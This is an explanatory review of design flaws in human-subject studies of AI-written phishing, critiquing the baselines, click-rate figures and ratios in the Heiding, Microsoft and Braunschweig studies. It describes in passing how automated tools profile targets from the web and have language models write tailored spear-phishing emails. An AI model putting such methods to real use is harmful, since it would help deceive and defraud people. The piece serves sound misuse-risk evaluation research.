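# Design flaws in human-subject studies of AI phishing and persuasion

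## What are these studies trying to measure?

Human-subject studies of AI phishing and persuasion test how well a language model can deceive or convince people. In some, researchers send people simulated phishing emails, some written by AI and some by humans, and count how many people fall for each kind. In others, an AI system and a human each argue a point with members of the public, and researchers record how often each changes people's minds. The main result is usually a comparison, such as that the AI did several times better than the humans, or as well as an expert. The value of that comparison depends on how the researchers designed the study.

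Phishing is a type of social engineering, in which the attacker manipulates a person instead of breaking into a machine. The *social engineering* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary lists the aims as obtaining sensitive information, gaining unauthorised access and committing fraud. In phishing, the electronic form, the attacker poses as a bank, an employer or a colleague and sends a message, usually an email, asking the recipient to open a link, download a file or type in a password. The message and its cover story are together called the lure.

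*Phishing*, a page in the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques, distinguishes targeted attacks from mass ones. In generic phishing, attackers send the same deceptive message to many people, while in spear phishing they tailor it to one person or a small group, for instance by mentioning a project the recipient works on.

Persuasion is broader than phishing and mostly legal. It means changing what someone believes or does by argument or appeal, and it doesn't require deception. A phishing email is a narrow kind of persuasion in which the sender lies about who they are to get the recipient to take one action soon.

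### Three questions

Most readers want these studies to measure uplift, the difference AI makes to what a given attacker achieves. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as what a user gains beyond what conventional tools already allow. So the attacker without AI still has a search engine and other people's templates.

Not everyone likes the term "uplift", partly because the effect it names can be zero or negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because it presupposes an improvement. The paper also points out that OpenAI has used the term for something different, changes between model versions. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, keep the term but concede that it is a misnomer, since some studies find no gain from AI access.

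Measuring the AI's effect requires a baseline, the condition against which researchers compare the AI's result. Much of the trouble with published figures comes from the choice of baseline, because there are three different questions and each requires its own.

One question is whether AI writes better messages than a person. A fair test gives the model and the human writer the same facts about the target and the same cover story, so that only the writer differs. Another is whether messages tailored to the recipient work better than mass-mailed ones. Here the writer should stay the same while the message changes. The uplift question is whether an attacker achieves more with AI than the same person would without it.

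Whether AI writes better phishing emails and whether it helps attackers are separate questions that can have opposite answers. Suppose a fraudster working by hand can research and write 10 tailored emails a day, and 3 recipients click. With a model, the fraudster sends 1,000 emails of equal quality a day, and 300 recipients click. The model's emails are no more effective individually, since 30% of recipients click either way, but the attacker gets a hundred times as many clicks. A model might also write much better lures for a gang that earns nothing extra because spam filters block all its emails.

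A carefully designed study that assigns recipients to different messages can measure the effect of authorship or tailoring. Estimating uplift from such a study requires further assumptions about how many messages the attacker sends and at what cost. To test uplift directly, researchers have to randomise the attackers, giving AI to some and withholding it from others.

### Five kinds of study

In a workplace simulation, an organisation sends harmless phishing messages to its staff and logs what they do. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 such emails, which a research university sent to 19,341 employees over 17 campaigns.

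Other researchers recruit volunteers, tell them something about the study, and then send the lures. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested 101 participants in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. The briefing is what participants hear before the test begins, and whether it mentions phishing matters a good deal.

In a judgement task, participants rate messages or say what they would do with them, and nobody tries to deceive them in their own inbox. For example, *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 1,436 evaluations of AI-generated spear phishing messages, and in 36.9% of those evaluations the participant chose the option to open the link. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) instead judged the quality and suspiciousness of emails.

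In live conversation studies, participants talk with an AI or a human who can adapt to each reply. Researchers record whether participants changed an opinion, disclosed information or did as asked. In survey experiments on attitudes, which are simpler, participants read a persuasive text by an AI or a human, or nothing persuasive, and mark their opinion on a scale. These experiments measure the shift in points on that scale and involve no real or simulated crime.

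These designs differ in ecological validity, meaning how closely the test resembles the situation it is meant to represent. In *SoK*, a review of 45 phishing studies, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2022) rate simulations high because people meet the message during ordinary work. However, simulations yield little data per person, and imitating a real company's emails raises legal and ethical problems. Judgement tasks give the experimenter far more control and data, with around 40 emails in the average study. But participants may be warier than usual because they know they are in a study, or more careless because nothing is at stake. Zhuo and colleagues consider both possible, so readers can't tell in which direction to correct the results.

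The designs also lack a common measure. In *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies*, Baki and Verma (2021) review 82 experiments and warn that "accuracy" may mean different things in them, since some researchers staged attacks on their participants while others asked people to label examples. They could not calculate the effect size for 45 of the experiments because too little data had been published.

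### The steps of an attack

An attack has to get through several steps before it does harm. The mail system delivers the message. The recipient opens it, clicks the link, and enters a password or other details on the page it opens. Then the attacker uses those details, and somebody suffers a loss. *SOK* (Das, Baki and colleagues, 2019) also describes the attacker doing reconnaissance and building a fake website before sending anything.

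Each study observes only some of these steps. Even the official definitions differ on which steps must occur. NIST lists one definition of phishing that requires only an attempt to acquire data, and another that requires the attacker to trick people into disclosing it.

The most common measure is the click rate, the share of recipients who open the link in a message. The rate means little unless the denominator is stated. Suppose an experimenter sends 1,000 emails. The mail system delivers 900, recipients open 400, and 100 people click. The click rate is 10% of emails sent, 11% of emails delivered or 25% of emails opened, and any of the three could appear in a headline.

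Real logs have the same difficulty. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, employees clicked in 12.47% of cases and reported the message as suspicious in 5.62%. They opened 35.15% of messages and submitted credentials in 2.99% of cases, but the open rate covers only campaigns with open tracking switched on, and the credentials rate covers only campaigns where that measure applied. Dividing 2.99 by 12.47 therefore doesn't give the share of clickers who submitted credentials, because the two rates come from different sets of emails.

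Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026) describes a much larger data set. The security company Fortra analysed 14 million recipients of simulated phishing and found a click rate of 5.42%, a password submission rate of 1.99% and a reporting rate of 10.5%. If the first two rates share a denominator, more than a third of those who clicked also submitted a password. The ratio of clicks to stolen passwords isn't fixed, so an AI lure that doubles clicks won't necessarily double stolen passwords.

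None of these studies can measure the last step, the loss, because nobody running a harmless test steals anything. In a judgement task, researchers observe none of the steps. The 36.9% in *Engineered Persuasion* is a share of stated intentions, given by people who were shown a message and asked about it. It would be a mistake to compare it with Fortra's 5.42% and conclude that AI had made phishing seven times as effective.

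### Ratios and differences

Once a study has two success rates, there are two standard ways to compare them. The risk difference is one rate minus the other. The risk ratio is one divided by the other. Take two invented companies, each of which sends its staff a human-written lure and an AI-written one:

| | Click rate, human-written | Click rate, AI-written | Risk ratio | Risk difference | Extra clicks per 1,000 recipients |
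|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 2% | 4% | 2 | 2 percentage points | 20 |
| Company B | 30% | 60% | 2 | 30 percentage points | 300 |

The AI lure doubled the click rate at both companies, but that meant 20 more people in every thousand clicked at company A and 300 more at company B.

Work on AI risk tends to favour the ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues propose it as the main measure of harmful uplift because it has no units and so can be compared across very different tasks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the expected probability that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the baseline probability.

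One weakness of the ratio for phishing is that it has a ceiling, since no more than 100% of people can click. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety team. If 30% of people already click on the baseline message, the ratio can't exceed 3.3 even if everyone clicks on the AI's message, so it could never reach 5.

The ratio also becomes infinite when the baseline is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability, which makes sense for someone who could not have made a pathogen unaided. But in a small phishing test, a baseline of zero may be luck. If the true click rate is 5%, a group of 20 recipients will produce no clicks more than a third of the time. It is safest to publish both raw rates with their denominators, so that readers can calculate whichever comparison they need.

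### Confounds

A confound is a second difference between two conditions that could explain the result. If the AI's emails go out on Tuesday morning and the human's on Friday evening, the timing is a confound.

In the phishing campaigns that Hydari and colleagues studied, employees who clicked were immediately shown a training page. In the next campaign, 20.04% of them clicked again, compared with 9.25% of those who had not clicked before. Only people who had clicked saw the page, and many of them would have clicked again whatever the university showed them, so the raw gap of nearly 11 percentage points overstates the effect of the training. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Hydari and colleagues estimated that the earlier click and its training page together raised the click rate by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

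The usual remedy is random assignment, in which a computer picks by chance who receives which message, so that both groups have similar proportions of cautious and careless people. Random assignment doesn't remove differences between the messages themselves. If every AI-written lure mentions the recipient's own work and every human-written one is a mass mailing, researchers can't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of tailoring, however many people take part.

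### Who uses the results

AI developers are one audience for these studies, since several have promised to watch for uplift before releasing a model. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a pledge by Google to track assistance with high-impact cyber attacks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that sets its limit for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at "material uplift" and relies on trials comparing people with and without the model. The review marks the framework down for never defining how much uplift is material. Because the threshold is so loose, deciding whether a model has crossed it depends even more on the measured uplift.

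Security companies also publish threat reports, which describe current dangers to their customers. A summary of Microsoft's Digital Defense Report for 2025 gives click-through rates of 54% for AI-automated phishing and 12% for "standard attempts", the same figures Heiding and colleagues published the year before. Organisations run their own simulations to decide whom to train and whether the training works.

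Errors in either direction can lead to bad decisions. If a weak baseline makes AI look twice as effective as it is, a risk model that multiplies a baseline probability by the study's effectiveness ratio will predict twice as many successful attacks as it should. A company may then buy software to detect AI-written text when its real problem is how much personal information about its staff is public. If volunteers guessed the purpose of the study and were on their guard, the figure may come out too low, and a developer could release a model with fewer safeguards than it needs.

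## What was the AI compared with?

The 54% and 12% in Microsoft's report match the results of one experiment on 101 volunteers recruited around universities. Heiding and colleagues posted the results as a preprint in 2024. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, gave a fuller account in a journal in February 2026. The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups, sent everyone a simulated phishing email and logged who clicked the link.

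| Group | Who wrote the email | Versions sent | Clicks | Click rate (of everyone in the group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Spammers, with edits by the researchers | One for the whole group | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Human expert | The researchers | One for the whole group | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| AI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | One per person | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| AI with human edits | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the researchers | One per person | 14 of 25 | 56% |

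The team published a click count only for the expert group. The other counts are inferred from the published rates and the total of 101 people.

An automated tool produced the AI emails. It searched the web for each volunteer, using the affiliation and field of work they had given at sign-up, and compiled a profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, then wrote an email based on the profile. In the fourth group, two researchers checked each email before it was sent. They changed the text of 48% of the emails, usually by a word or a few words, and corrected the background research in 8%. The edits were so slight that the team later pooled both sets of AI emails for another analysis. Each group produced 14 clicks, so we can't tell from the rates of 54% and 56% whether human editing helps.

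### What "350% better" means

In the preprint, Heiding and colleagues wrote that the AI emails performed "350% better than the control group". The AI emails' click rate of 54% was indeed 350% higher than the control group's 12%. But the human expert's email also had a click rate of 54%, so the 350% figure can't measure what AI adds. The journal abstract gives the four click rates but omits the 350% figure.

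The figure depends heavily on the control email. The study team started with spam from their own inboxes, but email programs sometimes blocked it, so they toned the text down until every program they tested accepted it. They also rejected several emails from a phishing archive at Berkeley because filters blocked them. The final control email invited researchers to a workshop.

This email differed from the AI emails in several ways besides its author, any of which could have put people off. Everyone in the group got the same text, with a generic greeting and a grammatical mistake in the opening line. It advertised a workshop with a fee of several hundred dollars, whereas the expert's email and the AI email printed in the paper both offered a chance to join a research project. The dates also look wrong. In the version printed in the preprint, the workshop starts on 1 February 2024, while the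 expert's email has an application deadline in November 2024. If all four groups got their emails in the same weeks, the control group was invited to pay for a course that had started about nine months earlier.

Although other choices weakened the control email, removing whatever triggered filters may also have made it more believable to people. Heiding and colleagues expected fewer than 5% of the control group to click. Had they been right, the same AI emails would have been more than ten times as effective as the control. The measured ratio depends on only three clicks in the control group, and a fourth would have cut it to 3.5.

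### What "on par with human experts" means

The researchers wrote the expert email themselves, and they wrote only one, although the plural "experts" suggests that the model was compared with several professionals. They followed Robert Cialdini's principles of influence and the V-Triad, a set of rules for designing phishing emails published by Arun Vishwanath, a member of the team. The email offered places on a cross-disciplinary project so that a single text would suit everyone in the group.

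Each person in the AI group received an email about their own work, while everyone in the expert group received the same email. The paper distinguishes "semi-personalised" emails, which use facts such as where someone studies, from "hyper-personalised" ones, which use their latest projects, interests and collaborators. The expert email was semi-personalised and the AI emails were hyper-personalised.

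The tie therefore has at least two explanations. Claude may write as well as the researchers do, with tailoring making little difference to these volunteers, or it may write less persuasively and the personal details made up for it. The volunteers' own explanations give some support to the idea that tailoring helped. About 40% of the responses in the AI groups mentioned personalisation as a reason to trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. This evidence is weak because people often don't know why they clicked, and the researchers categorised the answers together rather than independently.

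The study could have settled the matter with a fifth group, whose members received emails written individually by hand from the same sort of profile that the AI had. The researchers timed this work on four targets, and it took about 23 minutes of research and 10 minutes of writing per person. At that rate, emails for a group of 25 would have taken about 14 hours. But the researchers didn't include hand-tailored emails in the experiment.

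The AI also had expert help. Its instructions ran to more than 2,000 characters, contained the same persuasion rules the researchers followed in their own email, and took "significant effort" to refine. A model with a web search tool and an expert's instructions tied with the expert email. A beginner typing a request into a chatbot might get a much worse result.

"On par" is too strong even for these particular emails. With about 25 people per group, the true click rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

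### The link error

An appendix describes a mistake in 11 of the expert group's 24 emails. The link should have covered a short phrase, but it also covered the remaining 25 words, producing a large block of linked text. Only one participant mentioned it, and eight of the 11 recipients clicked.

Heiding and colleagues compare this rate, which they give as 72%, with the 54% for the whole expert group, which includes the same 11 people. The better comparison is with the 13 who received the email as intended, of whom 5 (38%) clicked.

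The paper gives three possible explanations. The larger link may have been easier to notice, the formatting error may have made the email seem more human, or the difference may be due to chance. Chance is a serious possibility, because a gap this large would turn up about one time in eight even if the error had no effect. But if the error did attract clicks, the expert email as designed had a click rate nearer 38%, well below that of the AI emails, and the reported tie was a result of the error.

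Here is the AI's click rate of 54% set against each of the baselines so far:

| Baseline | Click rate | AI rate divided by baseline | AI rate minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing, as the researchers expected it to perform | under 5% | more than 10 | more than 49 points |
| Control email, as it performed | 12% | 4.5 | 42 points |
| Expert email, correct link | 38% | 1.4 | 16 points |
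| Expert email, everyone | 54% | 1.0 | 0 points |
| Expert email, faulty link | 73% | 0.7 | −19 points |

The AI emails are the same in every row, but they are ten times as effective as one baseline and a quarter less effective than another.

### The researchers' reasons

Heiding and colleagues explain most of these choices, and some of the explanations are good. They wanted the control to represent the untargeted phishing that people ordinarily receive, so they started from real examples. Paid events are a common scam aimed at academics. They removed emails that filters had blocked, because they were studying how people react to phishing and people can't react to an email they don't receive. They add that the filters didn't block any of the AI emails.

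The expert email was meant to show how far an attacker can get by knowing only a few facts about a group. The paper says the email worked because all the volunteers had ties to universities, and that it would probably fail in a company. The paper also argues that the difference in tailoring is the point of the comparison, since AI can tailor emails to thousands of people and no human expert has time to do that.

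This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to compare two methods of attack. An attacker with a long list of targets would not spend half an hour on each, so a carefully written circular is a realistic alternative to the automated tool (although the team does count 30 minutes of expert time per email in its cost estimates). The experiment then shows that an automated system, once built, can do about as well as a good circular on an audience that suits the circular, but it doesn't show that the model writes as well as an expert, which is how most people will understand "on par with human experts".

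The result also gives some reason to doubt the defence. The researchers expected individually tailored emails to outperform a broad appeal when plenty of information about the target was public. Their tool found accurate and sufficient information for 88% of targets, yet the AI emails did no better than the circular.

### Did AI improve between 2023 and 2024?

The preprint also reports "a significant improvement" on the previous year, when AI had needed human help to match experts. The main comparison is with the team's own earlier experiment. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) tested emails on 112 people, again in four groups. All four emails offered a gift card for the same coffee chain. The control was an existing phishing email. GPT-4 wrote the second email, the researchers wrote the third using the V-Triad, and the fourth combined GPT-4 with the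 V-Triad.

The researchers published each click rate as a range. One end is the rate among all participants, and the other is the rate among "active" participants, meaning those who had either clicked or answered the final survey, so the range is not a margin of error. They calculated both rates because only 77 of the 112 people replied after the study to claim their reward, and they suspected that the others rarely checked their email.

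| Group | Everyone | Active participants only |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| Expert method (V-Triad) | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 with expert method | 43% | 81% |

Everyone who clicked counts as active, so leaving out inactive people can only raise the click rate. The figures imply that the researchers excluded about 13% of the expert group but nearly half of the combined group, so the combined group's rate rose much more. Among active participants, the combined method was slightly ahead of the expert method, by 81% to 79%, but among all participants it was 26 percentage points behind.

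In *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, the journal version of this study, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues conclude that the combined method did "almost as well or better" than the V-Triad alone, but this is true only for active participants. Their cost estimates use yet another figure for the expert method, 66%, which is outside their own range.

The 2024 rates count everyone in each group, so the fair comparison is with the lower figures from 2023. On that basis the AI's click rate went from 30% to 54%. The model had changed, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but so had nearly everything else:

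- In 2023 GPT-4 wrote one email for the whole group, in response to a single short request. The email didn't name the recipients' university, which the researchers later fixed with a small change of wording. In 2024 the model had long expert instructions and a profile of each recipient.
- The pretext changed from a gift card to a research opportunity. The 2023 volunteers had signed up in return for a gift card, so an email offering one may have seemed natural.
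- In 2023, anyone who didn't click got the same email again three days later. The account of the 2024 study describes no second attempt.
- The 2023 emails had a footer saying that they came from a research study, although the researchers thought few people read it.

The 2023 group most similar to the later AI group is the combined group, because the researchers used the V-Triad to guide the model in both. Measured from that group, the rise is from 43% to 54%, less than half as large.

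The human baseline also fell. The expert email's click rate dropped from 69% in 2023 to 54% in 2024, though the same researchers presumably didn't get worse at phishing in a year. The expert method led GPT-4 by 39 percentage points in 2023, but the AI and expert emails tied in 2024. The AI's 24-point gain closed part of that gap, and the expert's 15-point decline closed the rest. The expert's 2023 lead over the combined group was 26 points, and the same decline closed more than half of it.

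The 2024 test may have been harder, since the control's click rate fell too, from 19% to 12%. If so, the AI improved by more than its own click rate suggests. But the AI's emails gained individual tailoring between the two studies and the expert's didn't, so even the relative change isn't a clean measure of the model.

As a second kind of evidence, the researchers report the share of AI emails they would have left unchanged, which was 25% in 2023 and 71% in 2024. This is closer to a like-for-like comparison, but the researchers were grading the output of their own tool. The 2023 scores are also all multiples of 25%, as they would be if the team had graded only four emails. In the journal version, Heiding and colleagues also compare that 25% with the 88% of profiles that were accurate in 2024, although the first figure measures the quality of the writing and the second measures the quality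 of the background research. The 2023 study had no automated background research to grade.

The preprint also draws a straight line through the results from the two years to estimate performance in 2025, and predicts that models will soon overtake human experts. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the fit is no evidence of a trend.

Models probably got better at writing phishing emails between 2023 and 2024. To measure the improvement, the researchers would have had to give an old and a new model the same instructions and profiles, then send both sets of emails to volunteers from the same pool. They say that 101 people were too few to compare several models.

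### Choosing a human baseline

No human baseline is neutral, including those in these two studies, because researchers have to decide how skilled the human is, how much time that person gets and what they know about the target. Each decision shifts the result in a predictable direction.

A novice will usually write a weak lure, which makes the AI look good. A novice's lure is still the right baseline for testing whether AI lets unskilled people run attacks they couldn't run before, but then a novice should also operate the AI. If researchers compare a novice's email with the output of a prompt refined by an expert, they credit the model with the expert's skill.

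An expert with limited time will do better than a novice but worse than they could with more time, which also makes the AI look better. The 2024 expert group is an example. The researchers took care over the wording but did not research individual recipients. This baseline suits attacks on long lists of people, provided that the researchers report the time limit, since an expert with five minutes per target is a different baseline from an expert with an hour.

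The hardest baseline to beat is an expert who can research each target as thoroughly as the AI does and revise the email until it's right. It is the right comparison for attacks on a few valuable people, such as the finance director of a large company, where an attacker might spend a week on one target. A tie with this expert would be strong evidence that AI writes phishing emails at a professional level. Neither of the team's studies included such an expert.

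If a study compares AI emails with real criminal ones, the researchers can't have written a weak comparison email on purpose. But emails end up in archives and spam folders largely because a person or a filter recognised them, so the most convincing ones are likely to be missing, which again makes the AI look better than it should. The emails also become outdated, and criminals wrote them for people other than the study's participants. Collecting emails from attacks that succeeded would create the opposite bias.

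The result also depends on how closely the real email used as the control matches the others. In 2023, the control offered the same brand of gift card as the other three emails, and GPT-4's click rate was only 1.6 times the control's. In 2024, the control used a different pretext, and the AI's click rate was 4.5 times the control's. Better instructions and tailoring must explain some of the increase, but the worse match probably does too.

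Whichever baseline researchers choose, it would be better if people outside the team wrote it. In each study, the research team wrote both the expert email and the AI's instructions. Even with good intentions, they could hardly avoid putting more effort into one than the other.

### How the figure reached Microsoft's report

Microsoft's *AI's double-edged influence* (2025), the summary sheet for the company's Digital Defense Report, calls its 54% "a 4.5× increase" on the rate for "standard attempts". That ratio matches the experiment too, and Heiding and colleagues also use the sheet's phrase "AI-automated". The experiment is very probably the source, but the sheet doesn't cite it.

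In the full report, Microsoft (2025) stresses that it screens an average of 5 billion emails a day. A note on the summary sheet attributes the sheet's data to Microsoft's own incident response team unless otherwise stated, so readers could easily conclude that Microsoft had watched criminals' AI emails succeed 54% of the time in real inboxes. If the 54% figure does come from the experiment, it means that 14 of 26 volunteers clicked, after agreeing to receive what they thought were marketing emails.

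Microsoft's sheet also leaves out the expert email, which was written by people and also got 54%. Customers who see only 54% and 12% will think that AI makes phishing more than four times as effective. If they also saw the expert result, they would be more likely to conclude that a well-targeted email beats a poorly targeted one. The term "standard attempts" also describes the control only loosely, because the researchers had rewritten it to get past filters.

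"A 4.5× increase" is loose wording, because a rate that is 4.5 times as high has increased by 3.5 times its original value. Microsoft is also inconsistent about the size of the effect. *The state of cyber defense*, its web page introducing the same report, describes AI-driven phishing as "three times more effective than traditional campaigns", without citing a source or explaining what counts as a traditional campaign or as effective.

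## How much of the effect comes from personalisation and not from AI?

In the 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, the AI emails differed from the control email in both tailoring and authorship. Attributing the whole gap between 54% and 12% to AI therefore assumes that the tailoring had no effect.

Personalisation probably accounts for some of the effect, because it raised success rates before language models could write a passable email. *Spear phishing in organisations explained* (2017) tested this by emailing 593 employees to ask for personal details, with a personalised opening for a random half of them. Of the employees who got the general email, 19% gave their details, compared with 29% of those who got the personalised one.

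### The two-by-two design

To separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of AI, researchers can use a two-by-two design with four kinds of email: generic by AI, generic by a human, personalised by AI and personalised by a human. Comparing generic and personalised emails by the same author shows the effect of personalisation, and comparing the AI's personalised emails with the human's shows the effect of authorship. Both comparisons require everything else to stay the same, including the recipients and the topic.

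The design can also show whether the effect of personalisation depends on whether AI or a person wrote the email. AI might match a person at writing generic emails but be worse at writing personalised ones. Heiding and colleagues could not have detected such a difference, because everyone in their expert group got the same email and no group got a generic email written by AI.

### The Braunschweig experiment

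Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested all four combinations on the 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German technical university. The university already ran phishing exercises for its staff, and it warned them that another was coming. These are the click rates the team published:

| Author | Generic email | Tailored email |
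|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.7% (65 of 1,735) | 10.0% (330 of 3,310) |
| Human | 4.1% (79 of 1,918) | 24.2% (24 of 99) |

The 10.0% is a share of emails sent, while the other three rates are shares of emails delivered. Of the 3,177 AI-tailored emails that arrived, 10.4% got a click, and the calculations below use that figure.

An automated tool produced the AI-tailored emails. It searched the web for each person's email address and collected the text of the first five pages it found. Small language models then extracted the information about that person, condensed it into a profile, chose a sender from a list of invented senders and wrote the email. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the human-tailored emails. The researcher had the same list of senders, five minutes to read five web pages about each target and two minutes to write.

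The team created the AI version of the generic email by asking OpenAI's GPT-4o for three drafts and picking one. They adapted the human version from a template used in the university's earlier exercises.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI tailoring "almost triples the click rate", and they put the ratio at 2.74.

### Does tailoring almost triple clicks?

The 2.74 is the click rate for all tailored emails (354 of 3,276) divided by the rate for all generic ones (144 of 3,653). The tailored total includes 24 clicks on the human expert's emails, although the headline is about AI. Removing those clicks lowers the ratio only to 2.6.

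The larger problem is that the tailored and generic emails mostly went to different kinds of people. The team found public information online about 4,010 employees, and every tailored email went to someone in this group. It found none about the other 3,731, so it sent them all generic emails. Emails to this second group made up 85% of the generic emails that arrived.

Even when both groups received the same generic emails, people with public information clicked on 5.9% of them and people without it clicked on 3.6%. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in 80. One likely reason for the gap is that the group without public information contained more abandoned accounts. The mail system failed to deliver 17% of the generic emails to that group, compared with 9% for the other, and some of the delivered emails may have gone to inboxes nobody reads.

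The team foresaw this problem. Before sending anything, they picked 600 people with public information at random and sent them generic emails, 300 getting the AI's version and 300 the human's. These 600 are the right control group, because chance alone decided which people with public information got a tailored email. An appendix to the paper gives their clicks:

| Comparison | Tailored | Generic | Ratio |
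|---|---|---|---|
| Headline: all tailored against all generic | 354 of 3,276 (10.8%) | 144 of 3,653 (3.9%) | 2.7 |
| AI-tailored against all generic | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 144 of 3,653 (3.9%) | 2.6 |
| AI-tailored against generic, only people with public information | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 |
| The same, AI-written generic email only | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 1.5 |
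| The same, human-written generic email only | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 14 of 283 (4.9%) | 2.1 |

Among people with public information, the AI-tailored emails got 1.8 times as many clicks as the generic ones, and the gap is 4.5 percentage points instead of nearly 7. (If all rates are calculated per email sent, the ratio is 1.9.) Since the generic emails got only 32 clicks from this group, the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.2 to 2.5. The comparison in which AI wrote both emails provides even weaker evidence. Its ratio is 1.5, but the generic emails got only 18 clicks, and the data are barely compatible with tailoring having no effect.

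In their discussion of costs, Czybik and colleagues write that an attacker can achieve the 2.74 increase "for users with public information", but their appendix gives 1.8 for those users.

BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement by the Berlin research institute where some of the team work, has the same fault. It gives the effect as threefold in a subheading and 2.4-fold in the text. The 2.4 matches 10.0% divided by 4.1%, the rate for the human-written generic email, and that rate again comes mostly from people without public information.

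### The emails were about different things

Random assignment made the recipients comparable, but the emails differed in topic as well as personalisation. The generic email written by AI invited staff to a survey about the university's internal communications, and the one written by a human told them to change a password. The tailored emails were mostly about academic life, such as conference invitations, seminar announcements and proposals to collaborate. The ratio of 1.8 therefore also reflects any difference in appeal between these topics.

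The topic of a phishing email can greatly affect how often people click on it. *Different Seas, Different Phishes* (Braun, Hörnemann and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 68,000 simulated phishing emails at 36 organisations, mostly in German-speaking countries. Recipients clicked on 3% of the emails about a compromised account and 12% of those about a limited offer or an event not to be missed. Some of this difference may be due to the organisations, which helped to choose their own emails.

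The same data show how uncertain the effect of tailoring is. Spear phishing emails had a click rate of 10% and generic ones 7%, a ratio of 1.4. But if every campaign counts equally, whatever its size, the average click rates are 18% and 7%, a ratio of 2.5.

The password email in Braunschweig was also at a disadvantage because it closely resembled the emails in the university's earlier exercises, and staff may have recognised it. Two such exercises in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% among academic staff and 7.0% among other staff. The click rate for the AI-tailored emails was 2.0 times the first figure and 1.5 times the second. This comparison is rough because the years and groups of staff differ, but it suggests a ratio nearer 1.8 than 2.7.

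A fairer generic email would have been a conference invitation that mentioned nothing about the recipient. *Engineered Persuasion* comes closer to this. GPT-4o wrote every message, and all 180 participants judged messages at four levels of tailoring. At the lowest level, the researchers gave the model only the participant's workplace. They then added the participant's name and job title, then responsibilities, and finally a colleague's name and a shared project. Participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of messages at the lowest level and 43.0% at the highest, a ratio of 1.3.

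Here the author and the readers stayed the same, but the topic still varied somewhat because the model could invent a new story for each message. The ratio may understate the effect of tailoring, since even the least tailored messages named the participant's employer. Participants also knew that all the messages were simulated phishing, so the ratio may not hold for real inboxes.

### Why did people with the richest profiles click least?

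Czybik and colleagues expected that the more the tool found out about someone, the more convincing its email would be. They divided the people with public information into three roughly equal groups by the length of the profile the tool had written. The generic column below combines the AI-written and human-written versions.

| Length of profile | AI-tailored email | Generic email | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
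| Short | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) | 2.3 |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) | 1.8 |
| Long | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) | 1.2 |

Tailoring made almost no difference for people with long profiles. They clicked on generic emails about as often as everyone else, so they don't seem more careful in general, although ten clicks are too few to be sure.

The team's explanation is that the models repeat the facts when given only a few, which keeps the email short and specific, but paraphrase when given many and drift away from the person's actual work. The team supports this with three measures of shared wording. Profiles stuck more closely to the wording of the web pages when the tool had found little about the person. The median email reused 17% of a long profile and 18% of a short or medium one. Of the emails based on long profiles, 70% had very little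 overlap with the profile's most frequent words, compared with 65% for short profiles and 62% for medium ones.

These differences look too small to explain why the click rate fell by half. Judging by the reuse figures, the emails to people with long profiles may even have contained more personal material. Long profiles had more than 656 tokens (the words and parts of words in which models process text), and short ones had at most 476. Reusing 17% of a long profile therefore means at least 110 tokens, while reusing 18% of a short one means at most 86. Closeness to the web pages doesn't match the click rates well either, since it fell most between short and medium profiles, where the click rate hardly changed.

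Academics with long web profiles are probably more senior, and may get so many unsolicited conference invitations that they ignore them all. They could still treat a staff survey or a password reset as everyone else does. This explanation would fit the table equally well. The team could have distinguished between the explanations by giving the model only a few facts about a random half of the people with long profiles.

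Errors could also explain the result. Czybik and colleagues noticed that the tool sometimes mixed up the details of people with similar names, and a longer profile can contain more of these mistakes. In *Engineered Persuasion*, participants typed in their own details, so the model started from correct facts, and more detail did help. Even so, a third of their comments about personal details were negative, often because the model had added something false. One participant stopped trusting a message because it mentioned lesson plans, which were not part of their job.

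*Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, also suggests that more detail is not always better. In a phishing simulation at a professional services firm, AI emails tailored to the organisation got more people to complete the requested action than those tailored to the individual. The thesis suggests that very personal emails may arouse suspicion.

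### Did the AI write better emails than the human?

The generic emails show no clear advantage for AI. Among people with public information available about them, the AI-written email did better (6.8% to 4.9%), but among people without it, the human-written email did better (4.0% to 3.2%). Both differences are small enough to be chance, and the two emails were also about different things.

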